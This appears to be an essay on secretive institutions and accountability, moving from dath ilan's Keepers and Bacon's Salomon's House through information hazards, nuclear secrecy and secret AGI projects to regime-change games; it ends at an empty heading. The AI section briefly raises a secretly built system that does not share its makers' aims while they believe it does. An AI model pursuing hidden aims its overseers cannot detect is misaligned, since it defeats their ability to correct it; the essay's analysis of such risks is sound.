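# Secretive institutions that control what a society knows, and how to hold them accountable

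## The problem of a secretive institution that controls knowledge

A secretive institution is one that withholds from the public both certain knowledge and its reasons for withholding it. Intelligence services, weapons laboratories and some companies fit this description to varying degrees. Such an institution may be right to keep its secret, because some true information makes it easier to do harm, a risk that writers on the subject call an information hazard. But outsiders cannot check whether it is right, because it also withholds the evidence they would need. This old problem gets worse when the institution controls a technology that could make the institution impossible to remove.

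### The Keepers of dath ilan

The clearest statement of the problem comes from fiction. Dath ilan is an imaginary world that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, first sketched in a 2014 April Fool's Day post and later developed in serial stories. He designed it to be far better run than Earth. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *dath ilan*, it has a billion people, a single world government called Governance, an average IQ of 143 on Earth's scale, and schools that train everyone in careful reasoning. The Keepers, a separate group with much more rigorous training, handle dangerous ideas and act as a counterweight to Governance. When a dath ilani physicist thought of nuclear weapons, she told the Keepers before Governance.

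A few generations before the main stories, the highest Keeper meets in secret with the nine Legislators at the top of Governance, and then with a closed emergency assembly of its 324 Representatives. She tells them that the universe has turned out to be more dangerous than anyone had hoped. Civilization must slow or halt several major technologies and accept far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered. About a fifth of its ablest people, present and future, must appear to burn out or retire, and then work on a secret project. The project concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. She does not give the Representatives her full reasons. She could in principle, but there is no way yet to contain the explanation, so giving it now would add to the danger.

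She then kills herself in a way that destroys her brain, and the Representatives adopt the plan. Her world freezes nearly all its dead in the hope of reviving them, so she has given up that chance. Yudkowsky includes in the scene the objection that rewarding such a gesture teaches future leaders to make it, so a sensible assembly would ignore it. We can add that her death, though good evidence that she believed what she said, is very weak evidence that she was right, and a sincere mistake on this scale could delay a civilisation's progress by generations.

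Dath ilan has also hidden its own past by putting away all its old books and mothballing its old cities. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan*, a fan reference, adds that it did so at great expense and for secret reasons. Readers guess that the aim was to conceal how fast computers improve, and one character wonders whether it was to conceal gods. An ordinary citizen can see nothing that rules out either guess.

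### What the safeguards leave unproved

Yudkowsky clearly saw that this arrangement looks like it could become a tyranny, and he gave it protections. Keepers trade in open prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Citizens get the Keepers' conclusions without the reasons behind them. One such market gives a 97% chance that the frozen dead will wake. If a group makes thirty forecasts at that level, about one should be wrong, so the public could in principle check the Keepers' record. But this forecast cannot be checked until the distant future, and some can never be checked. For example, the Keepers bid against a harder push to teach children computer science, saying only that people would later vote it a bad idea. Civilization mostly does not do what the Keepers bid against, so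 nobody finds out whether their warnings were sound. Keltham, the dath ilani character who describes this, concedes that corrupt Keepers could steer Civilization in the same way.

Civilization also prepares to use force. Once a year the population rehearses a revolution, at a holiday called the Oops It's Time To Overthrow the Government Festival. Counting these rehearsals, Civilization spends more on its ability to defeat a corrupt military than on the military itself. It also designs the military to resist corrupt Keepers, and it maintains an order of Meta-Keepers whose only job is to watch the Keepers. These safeguards are more serious than anything most real states have. Even so, Keltham admits that nobody can be sure the public would win against the military and the Keepers combined. The public would also need to know what the Keepers have done in order to decide when to revolt. The Meta-Keepers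 may know this, but the public would then have to trust the Meta-Keepers.

Keltham once tried to audit Governance himself. He concluded that it could be hiding at most about 2% of the economy, unless a great many people were falsifying data together, which would be much easier if they had a good reason. He also puts the chance of a corrupt secret government at perhaps 2%, with little confidence. His exception comes close to describing his own world, where many of the ablest people have faked their retirements for a reason that seemed good to them.

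Ozy Brennan's *dark ilan*, fan fiction set in the same world, adds two more protections. Brennan's Keepers swear never to lie, though they may mislead with technically accurate statements, so citizens can rely on each statement but may still come away with a false impression. Citizens also have to take the oath on trust, since catching a Keeper in a lie would usually require knowing the hidden fact. The Keepers also recruit people who uncover the secret, and one in ten of those at the hidden AI laboratory had worked out for themselves that Civilization was hiding AGI. Recruiting them is humane and brings in people who are good at noticing when something is off, but it also removes from public life the people who could have warned everyone else. If everyone who uncovers the secret is recruited, citizens can infer nothing from the fact that no one has exposed the Keepers.

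### A secret underneath the secret

Brennan's plot shows that an institution may admit to keeping a secret and still not give its full reasons. Vellam, a cheese inspector of average intelligence, works out the AGI secret, keeps it to himself for two years, and finally reports it because he would rather live in isolation than inspect more cheese. At the laboratory he learns that the official reason for hiding history is that a record of the past would reveal how quickly computers improve. He comes to think that this cannot be the whole story. Hiding the growth of computing would require hiding only perhaps a century or two before the first computer, but civilization has hidden everything, down to whether fire came before agriculture. It has also left self-driving cars and computer vision in plain view, though they are much bigger hints that a thinking machine is possible.

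He takes this to a Keeper. She comments on his assumptions and his lack of specialist training, and suggests that other dangers might explain the gap, but he notices that she never says he is wrong. Eventually she tells him that the universe is already full of superintelligent beings, most of them indifferent to people, and that Civilization erased its history because humans had struck bargains with some of them. AGI was the smaller, fairly harmless secret, which the Keepers use as a test of character. The story is a comedy. A third secret, the existence of magic, follows within minutes of the second, and cats turn out to be sapient but keep quiet about it because humans would be annoying.

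The joke contains sound reasoning. Suppose a citizen wants to know whether the Keepers are hiding something bigger than what they have admitted. Let D stand for "there is a deeper secret" and A for "they admit the first one to someone who has found it". By Bayes's rule, the odds on D after the admission are the odds before it, multiplied by P(A | D) / P(A | not D). An institution with nothing more to hide would probably admit the first secret to someone who already knew it, and so would an institution that used the first secret as cover. The ratio is then close to 1, and the admission barely changes the odds. In Brennan's world it should raise them, if anything, because the Keepers keep a discoverable secret partly to find recruits for the deeper one.

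A confession also draws attention away from whatever is still hidden. Once Vellam's neighbours at the laboratory know about AGI, they can use it to explain every oddity that might have led them to discover more. Dath ilani schools already discourage suspicion by teaching ten-year-olds that Keepers constantly face false accusations of conspiracy. Vellam suspects that this lesson, though it may well be true, is also convenient.

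An insider can compare how much the institution hides with how much its stated reason requires it to hide. If it hides far more, there is probably another reason. Outsiders can use this test too, provided they can tell roughly what is missing. The test exposes only clumsy cover stories, since a well-made one would account for everything hidden.

### Salomon's House

The Keepers at least ask an assembly for consent. Four centuries earlier, Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, imagined a body that does not always tell the state what it has found. He probably wrote *New Atlantis* around 1623, according to the Francis Bacon Research Trust's *New Atlantis* page, and it was published in 1627, a year after his death. In it, lost sailors reach Bensalem, a Pacific island whose laws of secrecy for travellers let its people know most of the world while remaining unknown to it.

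The island's research college, Salomon's House, has thirty-six fellows, counting the offices Bacon lists, plus apprentices and a large staff. Twelve of the fellows sail abroad under the names of other nations and bring back books and experiments. The rest collect results, run new trials and draw general laws from them. The House has guns stronger than any European cannon, fires that burn in water and boats that travel underwater. A senior member tells the narrator that the fellows consult on which discoveries to publish and all take an oath to conceal the rest, "though some of those we do reveal sometimes to the State, and some not".

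Bacon doesn't say why the fellows keep some knowledge secret. Benjamin Farrington, in his lecture *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, says they withhold what might harm mankind. Bacon may have meant that, but his sentence covers whatever the fellows "think fit to keep secret", which could include much more. Farrington is a sympathetic reader, and his explanation shows how easily such a reader can credit a secretive body with a good motive it never stated.

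In Bacon's story, Salomon's House forbids its fellows, on pain of disgrace and fines, to present any natural work as more marvellous than it is. They need the rule because the House has whole rooms for producing illusions, and the speaker remarks that people with so many real wonders could easily deceive the senses if they chose. But the House made the rule itself, and Bacon mentions no outsider who enforces it. The story of how Bensalem became Christian shows why this matters. When a pillar of light with a cross on top appeared at sea, a fellow of the House, watching from one of the boats, declared it a true miracle and claimed that his order could tell miracles from illusions. By the narrator's time, the same order can produce artificial lights and every sort of optical trick. Bacon does not say whether it could do so when the pillar appeared, and an islander who wondered would have had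 to ask the House.

Bacon described the research college in *New Atlantis* but not the constitution around it, and he never specified who oversees the fellows. His chaplain William Rawley, who published the book, explained in a preface that Bacon had also meant to set out the laws of the best commonwealth but was drawn away by his work on natural history. Admirers in seventeenth-century England, including Samuel Hartlib and his circle, still tried to emulate the college, according to the Museum of the History of Science's *New Atlantis* entry.

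### Accountability and entrenchment

The fellows escape accountability in the narrow sense that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, proposes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens complains that the word has become a dustbin for good intentions. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, from a ruined reputation to a prison sentence. Another body may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a fault and parliament presses the minister. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later academic account, keeps the same sequence of explanation, judgement and consequences.

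Secrecy removes the information, and the other two parts fail without it. A forum that does not know what happened cannot ask the right question or tell a good answer from a bad one. It can still act. The 324 Representatives could have voted no, and a real parliament can cut a budget without reading the files. But if a forum routinely punishes silence, it treats a body that guards a real danger the same as one that hides its own crimes. The honest body has no way to stand out, and neither body has a reason to behave well, because the consequences do not depend on conduct.

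Consent in advance does not repair this, because the Representatives vote before the project starts, and for Bovens accountability means that an actor answers for what it has already done. The highest Keeper's argument leaves room for an explanation later, once Civilization can contain it. Accountability is only delayed if the assembly can insist on that explanation, but absent if it must wait until the Keepers choose to offer it. Publication alone would not be enough either. Bovens treats transparency only as a precondition of accountability, since facts can be public without any particular forum examining them.

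Entrenchment is worse than unaccountability. Rulers are entrenched when people can no longer remove or correct them, and an unaccountable body need not be entrenched. Dath ilan's revolution festival guards against entrenchment by keeping the public able to act, but it does almost nothing for accountability because the public doesn't learn from it whether to act.

Keltham offers a simple model of how one condition can turn into the other. In a village of farmers who pay for their own police, corrupt police are a small problem, because the farmers together can beat them and hire someone else. If the village grows rich and complex enough to produce powerful weapons, and only the police have them, the farmers can no longer overpower the police. Secrecy makes this change easier, because a body that decides which discoveries to release also decides whether anyone else gets the weapon or even hears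 of it. Outsiders may learn the truth only after they have lost the means to act on it. Good intentions would then help only so much, since well-meaning rulers also make mistakes and nobody could make them stop.

These questions now apply to frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI systems. They know things about their systems that outsiders cannot see, and they can use a system internally before the public hears of it, or without ever releasing it. They and the governments that deal with them have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. But if AI systems come to do the work for which rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, a group that avoids scrutiny for a few years might never have to face it.

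## Why knowledge is withheld, and how secrecy grows

The case for secrecy rests largely on information hazards. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogues these hazards and defines them as risks that the spread of true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

### Knowledge that does harm

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the specifics. A capable team that hears a fission bomb is possible can work out the details, and the first successful test shows every other team that the effort will pay off. An attention hazard can come from drawing attention to facts that anyone could already look up. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from,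 and an expert who publicly worries about one of them helps narrow that person's search.

Attention hazards explain why an institution may withhold its reasons as well as its knowledge. If a laboratory announces that it won't publish a paper because the method would make a virus deadlier, it has already revealed the most useful information in the paper. Refusing to explain is also risky, because people infer that whatever is hidden must be valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

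Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers harm of any kind to anyone, and his list includes an embarrassment hazard, the risk of distress or lost reputation when awkward facts come out. Such harm can matter to the public. He cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent once they knew detailed transcripts would be published. But because the definition is so broad, an official who hides his own blunder can truthfully say he is containing an information hazard. Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that in many cases the best response to a hazard is to do nothing, because the information does more good than harm.

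### A discovery that anyone could use

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a much more extreme danger: a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful to some degree, or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which represents a technology of the destructive kind.

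His main example supposes that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the example, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would want other physicists to stop publishing. If he kept his reason to himself, few would listen, and if he explained it, he would spread the recipe. A government that banned nuclear physics would face the same difficulty in parliament and in court, and the highest Keeper of dath ilan faces it too.

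Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best in such a world. Physicists who had lost their jobs would guess at the reason for the ban, some correctly, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. Society would therefore have to stop people from using what they knew. If one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, a world of eight billion contains eight thousand such people. Bostrom's answer is preventive policing good enough to intercept nearly all of them. He imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the feed, and officers respond to anything suspicious. Where states are the danger, he thinks the world would also need a global authority able to make them cooperate.

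Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes or solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy everything. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

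Bostrom also grants that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might entrench itself by never letting anyone try an alternative. His argument therefore weighs one possibly permanent disaster against another, and he does not settle which matters more. He says the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. But if the evidence for a particular danger is too dangerous to share, the people who would run the surveillance may be the only ones able to judge whether it is necessary. Heavy surveillance might also radicalise some of the people being watched and so increase the number who want to do damage.

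### When any one person can release a secret

A gentler arrangement would let everyone who holds a dangerous fact decide for themselves whether to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this goes wrong even if all of them mean well. Suppose that release would do more harm than good, that n people could each release the information, and that each independently has a probability p of wrongly judging release to be safe. The secret survives only if all n people judge correctly, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of release is therefore

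P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In one of their examples, the true value of acting is −1, and each person's estimate of it contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the act worthwhile. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. Even if people were careful enough that each had only a 1% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one person in a group of a hundred would release the secret would still be 63%.

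Under the principle of conformity, the paper's proposed remedy, people who could act alone should hold back enough to cancel this bias. They can pool their evidence, take a majority vote, or demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. Under the paper's assumptions, someone who would act on any positive estimate if nobody else could act should require an estimate of at least 0.54 when two people could act, and at least 1 when four could.

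The formula assumes people make their mistakes independently. If all hundred have read the same briefing, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release falls towards p. But they may also agree to keep a secret they should have published. The voting remedy has a similar weakness. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but a vote among his colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have kept them secret.

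Bostrom and colleagues discuss this case and concede that, given how much progress came from mavericks, it is not at all clear that their principle would have done good over the whole of history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, starts from that concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who did damage, and that a fairer vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included outsiders. But outsiders can't vote sensibly on a document they aren't allowed to read, and the institution chooses who may read it, so deferring to the group would often mean deferring to the institution.

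The same arithmetic can work against disclosure. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse arises when any one member of a group can block an action, as well as when any one can take it. Suppose a harmless document needs the consent of five agencies, each with a 16% chance of wrongly objecting. The document then has a 58% chance of staying secret. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), a US panel under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, similarly complained that reviews by multiple agencies caused multiple delays in releasing old records.

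### Why officials withhold too much

An official deciding whether to release a document has personal reasons to withhold it. If he releases something and an enemy uses it, his superiors can trace the damage to him. The voters, historians and other departments who lose out when he withholds something harmless usually don't know what they are missing. Suppose that releasing a document is worth $100,000 to the public but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000, so he should release it. But he receives none of the $100,000, and he takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of ending his career. Even an honest official can easily get into the habit of withholding everything doubtful.

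The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* describes secrecy as a form of government regulation, but one whose extent and content the public cannot know. A factory owner who thinks a safety rule is pointless can read it, lobby against it and sue. Someone harmed by a needless secret has no evidence to present, and a government lawyer can answer any challenge by saying that the reason for the secrecy is also secret. Secrecy therefore faces almost none of the usual pressure against over-regulation.

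Officials can also come to value secrets because they benefit from holding them. Bostrom quotes the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to deeper secrets brings status within the secret world and is the main source of power for many insiders. People whose position depends on holding information will sincerely believe that publishing it is dangerous.

### Nuclear secrecy in the United States

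American nuclear secrecy began with an unusually strong justification. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed a year after Hiroshima, created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a legal category called "restricted data". This category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would be safe. An ordinary document becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data are "born secret", which means the law treats them as secret from the moment they exist, whoever thinks of them. This makes some sense for an idea hazard, since a bomb design is equally dangerous whoever works it out. It also means that a physicist who doesn't work for the government could create a state secret in her own research.

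Within a year the Commission was also using secrecy to protect itself from lawsuits and bad publicity. Government doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it, mostly without the patients' informed consent. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote a memorandum for the Commission on such human experiments. He told staff to classify as secret any document about them that might adversely affect public opinion or lead to lawsuits. He gave no military reason. The papers were an information hazard by Bostrom's definition, because releasing them could harm the Commission. Patients could not sue over experiments they did not know about, and the public did not see the memorandum until the 1990s.

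The "born secret" rule reached a court in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out the basic mechanism of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to print his article. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the magazine's staff believed that secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending this was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only restrict the press. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur containing much the same information. The government dropped the case,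 the magazine printed the article, and no higher court ever ruled on whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional.

Both sides had a point. Morland was exactly the kind of unilateralist the formula describes, though Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether he did harm. But the judge's reasoning would justify suppressing nearly anything that a government linked even weakly to nuclear war, because the imagined loss from such a war is so large. The lawsuit also created an attention hazard, since any reader could infer from it that Morland was probably close to the truth.

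By the 1990s, secrecy extended far beyond weapons. About two million officials and another million contractors could classify information, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) quotes the Moynihan Commission's conclusion that secrets were whatever anyone with a stamp decided to stamp secret. The Commission's chapter *Rethinking Classification* blamed a "default" to classification, in which staff classified by rote. In an internal study that it later declassified, the CIA (2013) traced overclassification through the system's whole history, back to its nineteenth-century precursors.

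The CIA and the Commission, whose members included John Deutch, a recent director of the agency, and legislators from both parties, had seen secrets that were still in force. A sceptic could object that historians see only the secrets officials have released, which are naturally the harmless ones, but that objection is weak against people with this access. They also thought that overclassification put the important secrets at risk. Leaks had become "almost routine", and the Commission argued that officials would protect real secrets better if they had fewer secrets to protect.

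The Commission asked Congress for a law to govern classification, with time limits on most secrets. Its members then introduced a bipartisan bill, the Government Secrecy Act (Congressional Research Service, *Managing Secrecy*). Nearly twenty years later, Tom Blanton told Congress that it still needed to write such a law and that most of the Commission's recommendations had never been carried out (*National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, 2016). Meanwhile, Steven Aftergood complained in *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* that officials still called fifty-year-old intelligence budgets sensitive. Knowing about overclassification has done little to reduce it, because Congress has mostly left the rules to the executive branch, whose officials benefit from them.

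### Arguments that nobody may check

Secrecy can also protect bad reasoning, even among people with no wrongdoing to hide. Some people who work on preventing engineered pandemics say this happens in their field. Senior people disagree about which ideas are too dangerous to discuss, and they can't easily explain the limits to junior colleagues without discussing those ideas. The junior colleagues learn to defer, and they keep to a short list of approved projects, such as better protective equipment, without knowing why those projects were approved.

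Suppose an advocate asks a government to stockpile powered respirators for 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population. At $500 each, the respirators would cost $40 billion, and they last about five years. A finance minister would reasonably ask what kind of pathogen justifies the expense and why ordinary masks would not be enough. A full answer requires a detailed account of how an attacker might cause a pandemic, which the advocate has promised not to give. The minister must then trust her or refuse the request. The same secrecy prevents anyone from openly comparing the risk from pathogens with other risks, and so from noticing when a risk estimate is badly wrong.

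The advocates could keep their threat models private and still write down rules for what people may discuss, appoint someone to answer questions about doubtful cases, and debate the sensitive material in a closed forum that includes critics. One funder of such work has admitted that some of the silence comes from lack of time, donors' feelings and concern for public relations. Outsiders can't distinguish silence for these reasons from silence meant to prevent harm.

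### Whether to build advanced AI in secret

AI developers face the same choice, but the system they keep secret may soon do much of their thinking for them. The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the system and remove its safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of protection against theft. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) reported that no company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies were even further from meeting the top levels, which are meant to stop states. When the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez asked whether China might steal an American company's weights, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called it "quite plausible".

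Kokotajlo is the best-known critic of developing AI in secret. A former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, he wants model weights kept secure but objects to secrecy about what the systems can do and how their makers judge them safe. His *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025) argues that the leaders of a project to build AGI would hide their progress for fear of rivals, public anger and being shut down. A few dozen people would then decide whether the system was trustworthy. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and a small group calculated that it would not. Kokotajlo expects AI projects to face equally serious questions and to answer them with less calculation and more guesswork.

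He thinks the most likely result is a system that does not share its makers' aims, while the few people in charge believe that it does. If it did share them, those few people would hold unprecedented power. He also expects them to tell the President early. A President who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who had already joined it would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor.

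Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make rivals race harder, and that the safest course was for well-meaning people to reach AGI first. He now believes that rivals are already racing as hard as they can, and that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse the power it gave them. He also expects the Chinese government to learn most of the secret by spying. He notes that the Soviet government found out about the Manhattan Project's bomb even though it was kept secret from Congress.

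That comparison supports him only up to a point. Bostrom reports that without spies the Soviet bomb would have come a year or two later, so better secrecy would have delayed it only briefly. A year might matter far more in AI, if the leading systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Secrecy may also still work against rivals that spy less well than the Soviet Union did, such as smaller companies, which could otherwise learn from a public announcement that a new ability was within reach.

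Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish the abilities of their best internal systems once these pass agreed thresholds, keep a written case for their safety open to public comment, and let employees criticise it without asking permission. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models in internal use. By the unilateralist's formula, if each of ten thousand researchers has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of attempting serious misuse, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. But they would use the model through an interface that the company watches and can shut off, so an attempt would be far less dangerous than a leak of the weights. Kokotajlo expects between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to go into checking the systems, and even a tenfold increase would probably justify the risk. His other proposals don't require access to the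 model.

A separate dispute is whether one project or several should build the most advanced systems. Belfield favours a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, which would gradually absorb the other projects. He argues that it would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than projects run by technology companies or single nations, and that training will soon cost more than almost any company can afford.

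The arithmetic supports his view on theft. If five projects each have a 20% chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is 67%. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below that, even with every spy concentrating on it. The risk from concentrated power is harder to assess. Suppose each project has a 20% chance of falling under the control of people who would abuse it. If the other projects can restrain a bad one, all five must go wrong before nobody is left to resist, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. But if any one of them can pull far enough ahead to overpower the rest, the chance of disaster is 67% again. The failures would also not be fully independent, since one government could seize all five. Several projects are therefore safer against abuse of power only while they stay close in ability. Outsiders can also compare several projects,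 which makes it hard for a company to claim that a test is impossible if a competitor has just run it.

A single project need not hide its existence or its results. Belfield wants outside evaluators to test the systems, and an international agency to monitor national rules and perhaps inspect data centres. His proposals assume that advanced training will keep needing enormous, visible computing sites. He concedes that they would be much less effective if new methods needed less computing power. Such methods would also make it easier to train a powerful system in secret.

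## How control of information keeps a group in power

Any group that develops something powerful in secret will eventually face people who suspect it and want to stop it, and they will nearly always outnumber it. A ruler depends on soldiers to follow orders and officials to come to work, and he falls when enough of them stop. But anyone who stops alone is likely to lose their job or go to prison. So each person has to guess what the others will do, and a ruler who can influence those guesses may survive even if almost everyone wants him gone.

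### The regime-change game

In economists' standard model of this problem, each citizen in a large population chooses whether to attack the regime. Each attacker loses c, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the danger and trouble involved, and gains 1 if the regime falls. The regime falls if the share of citizens attacking is at least θ (theta), which measures its strength. A regime with θ at or below zero collapses by itself, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody attacks. In between, the regime falls only if enough citizens attack, and control of information can decide whether they do. The "citizens" can also be a smaller group, such as army officers or senior officials.

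Suppose everyone knows that θ is 0.5. If each citizen expects all the others to attack, attacking is worthwhile, so they all attack. If each expects the others to stay at home, an attacker would lose c and gain nothing, so nobody attacks. Either expectation would prove correct, so the model can't predict which outcome will happen.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, two economists, found a way round this in 1993 by giving each player a slightly different private impression of the facts. In the regime-change game, each citizen sees a signal x, equal to θ plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Assume also that before seeing her signal she thinks no level of strength likelier than any other (a "diffuse prior"). Citizens then attack if their signal is at or below some cutoff x*. The share who attack a regime of strength θ is

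A(θ) = Φ((x* − θ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A stronger regime produces higher signals and so faces fewer attackers. There is therefore exactly one critical strength, θ*, at which the share attacking equals the share needed:

Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*

Weaker regimes fall and stronger ones survive. A citizen whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent between attacking and staying at home, so she must put the chance that the regime falls at c. Given her signal, she believes that θ is normally distributed around x*, which means that

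Φ((θ* − x*)/σ) = c

Because the normal curve is symmetric, the left-hand sides of the last two equations add up to 1. So θ* + c = 1, or

θ* = 1 − c

Intuitively, the citizen at the cutoff does not know how her signal ranks among everyone else's, so she treats every possible share of attackers as equally likely. The chance that the share reaches θ* is then 1 − θ*, and she is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when that chance equals c. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) derives a threshold of the same form, 1 − r, with uniformly distributed errors and a policy r that everyone can observe, so the errors need not follow a bell curve.

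If the ruler raises c from 0.3 to 0.6, perhaps with longer prison sentences for protesters, the critical strength drops from 0.7 to 0.4, which saves every regime with a strength between those two numbers. For example, half the population is enough to bring down a regime with a strength of 0.5, whatever the value of c. But if signals are very precise, nearly everyone attacks it when c is 0.3 and hardly anyone does when c is 0.6. Even when c is 0.6, each person would have a net gain of 0.4 if everyone attacked, but they stay at home largely because they expect others to do the same.

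A few fearless people can make a regime easier to overthrow. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) adds a share α of partisans who attack regardless of their signals. Repeating the derivation with them gives θ* = 1 − c(1 − α). If one citizen in ten is a partisan and c is 0.6, the critical strength rises from 0.4 to 0.46. The partisans are too few to overthrow a regime of strength 0.45 by themselves, but it falls because other citizens know the partisans will attack and so join them. This gives a ruler a reason to remove such people quietly, as Brennan's Keepers do when they recruit citizens who have uncovered the secret.

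The evidence for the game is weaker than its neat formula suggests. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits a version of it to data on coups, but notes that laboratory experiments have given this family of models only limited support. Models in which people think just a few steps ahead about each other often fit better. The game also rewards only those who attack, whereas after a real revolution even people who stayed home get the new government, so real uprisings should be harder to start than uprisings in the game.

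Baker and colleagues distinguish between whether people would gain from the regime's fall and whether they could bring it about. If people would not gain, nobody tries to overthrow the regime, however weak it is. A ruler who controls information can influence either factor.

### Hidden propaganda and hidden opinions

A ruler can change what people believe about his strength without changing c. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) extends the game by letting the regime use propaganda to look stronger than it is. Suppose that c is 0.3, signals are very precise, and the regime secretly adds 0.2 to each one. If citizens suspect nothing, they still attack when their signal is below about 0.7. A regime of strength 0.6 now looks like 0.8 and survives, and only regimes weaker than about 0.5 fall.

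Edmond's citizens, however, know that the regime has reason to exaggerate its strength. If every regime exaggerated by 0.2, they would subtract 0.2 and the threshold would go back to 0.7. But different regimes exaggerate by different amounts. One that is going to fall anyway has no reason to pay for propaganda, and a very strong one needs little. Regimes that are just strong enough to be worth saving use it most. So a citizen with a reassuring signal can't tell whether the regime is strong or is fragile and exaggerating a lot, and she knows that other citizens can't tell either.

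Edmond finds that, with a fixed number of sources, very precise signals make the regime harder to overthrow, because a manipulated message reaches everyone clearly. Adding more sources makes the regime easier to overthrow, unless controlling many of them is not much harder than controlling one. An institution that is the only source on some subject therefore has a large advantage, even over people who know it has an interest in misleading them.

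People may also misjudge each other's views. Social or political pressure can lead people to publicly express views they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he imagines ten people who each join the opposition once it reaches a certain share of the population. Their thresholds, in per cent, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person protests alone, and the opposition stays at 10%. If one of the 20s were 10 instead, that person would join the first, which would bring in the remaining 20, then the 30, and so on until 90% were in revolt. The two societies look identical before the revolt, and a secret policeman who interviewed nine of the ten people could easily miss the difference.

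Kuran wanted to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including the dissidents who led them. In a survey he cites, taken a few months later, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had totally surprised them and only 5% said they had expected it. People usually overstate how much they foresaw, so these answers are fairly convincing. The survey doesn't prove that thresholds like these caused the revolution, because nobody can measure a threshold before someone acts on it. The Soviet Union had also made clear that it would no longer send troops to save its allies, which lowered θ for all of these allies at once.

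### Rulers who seem competent

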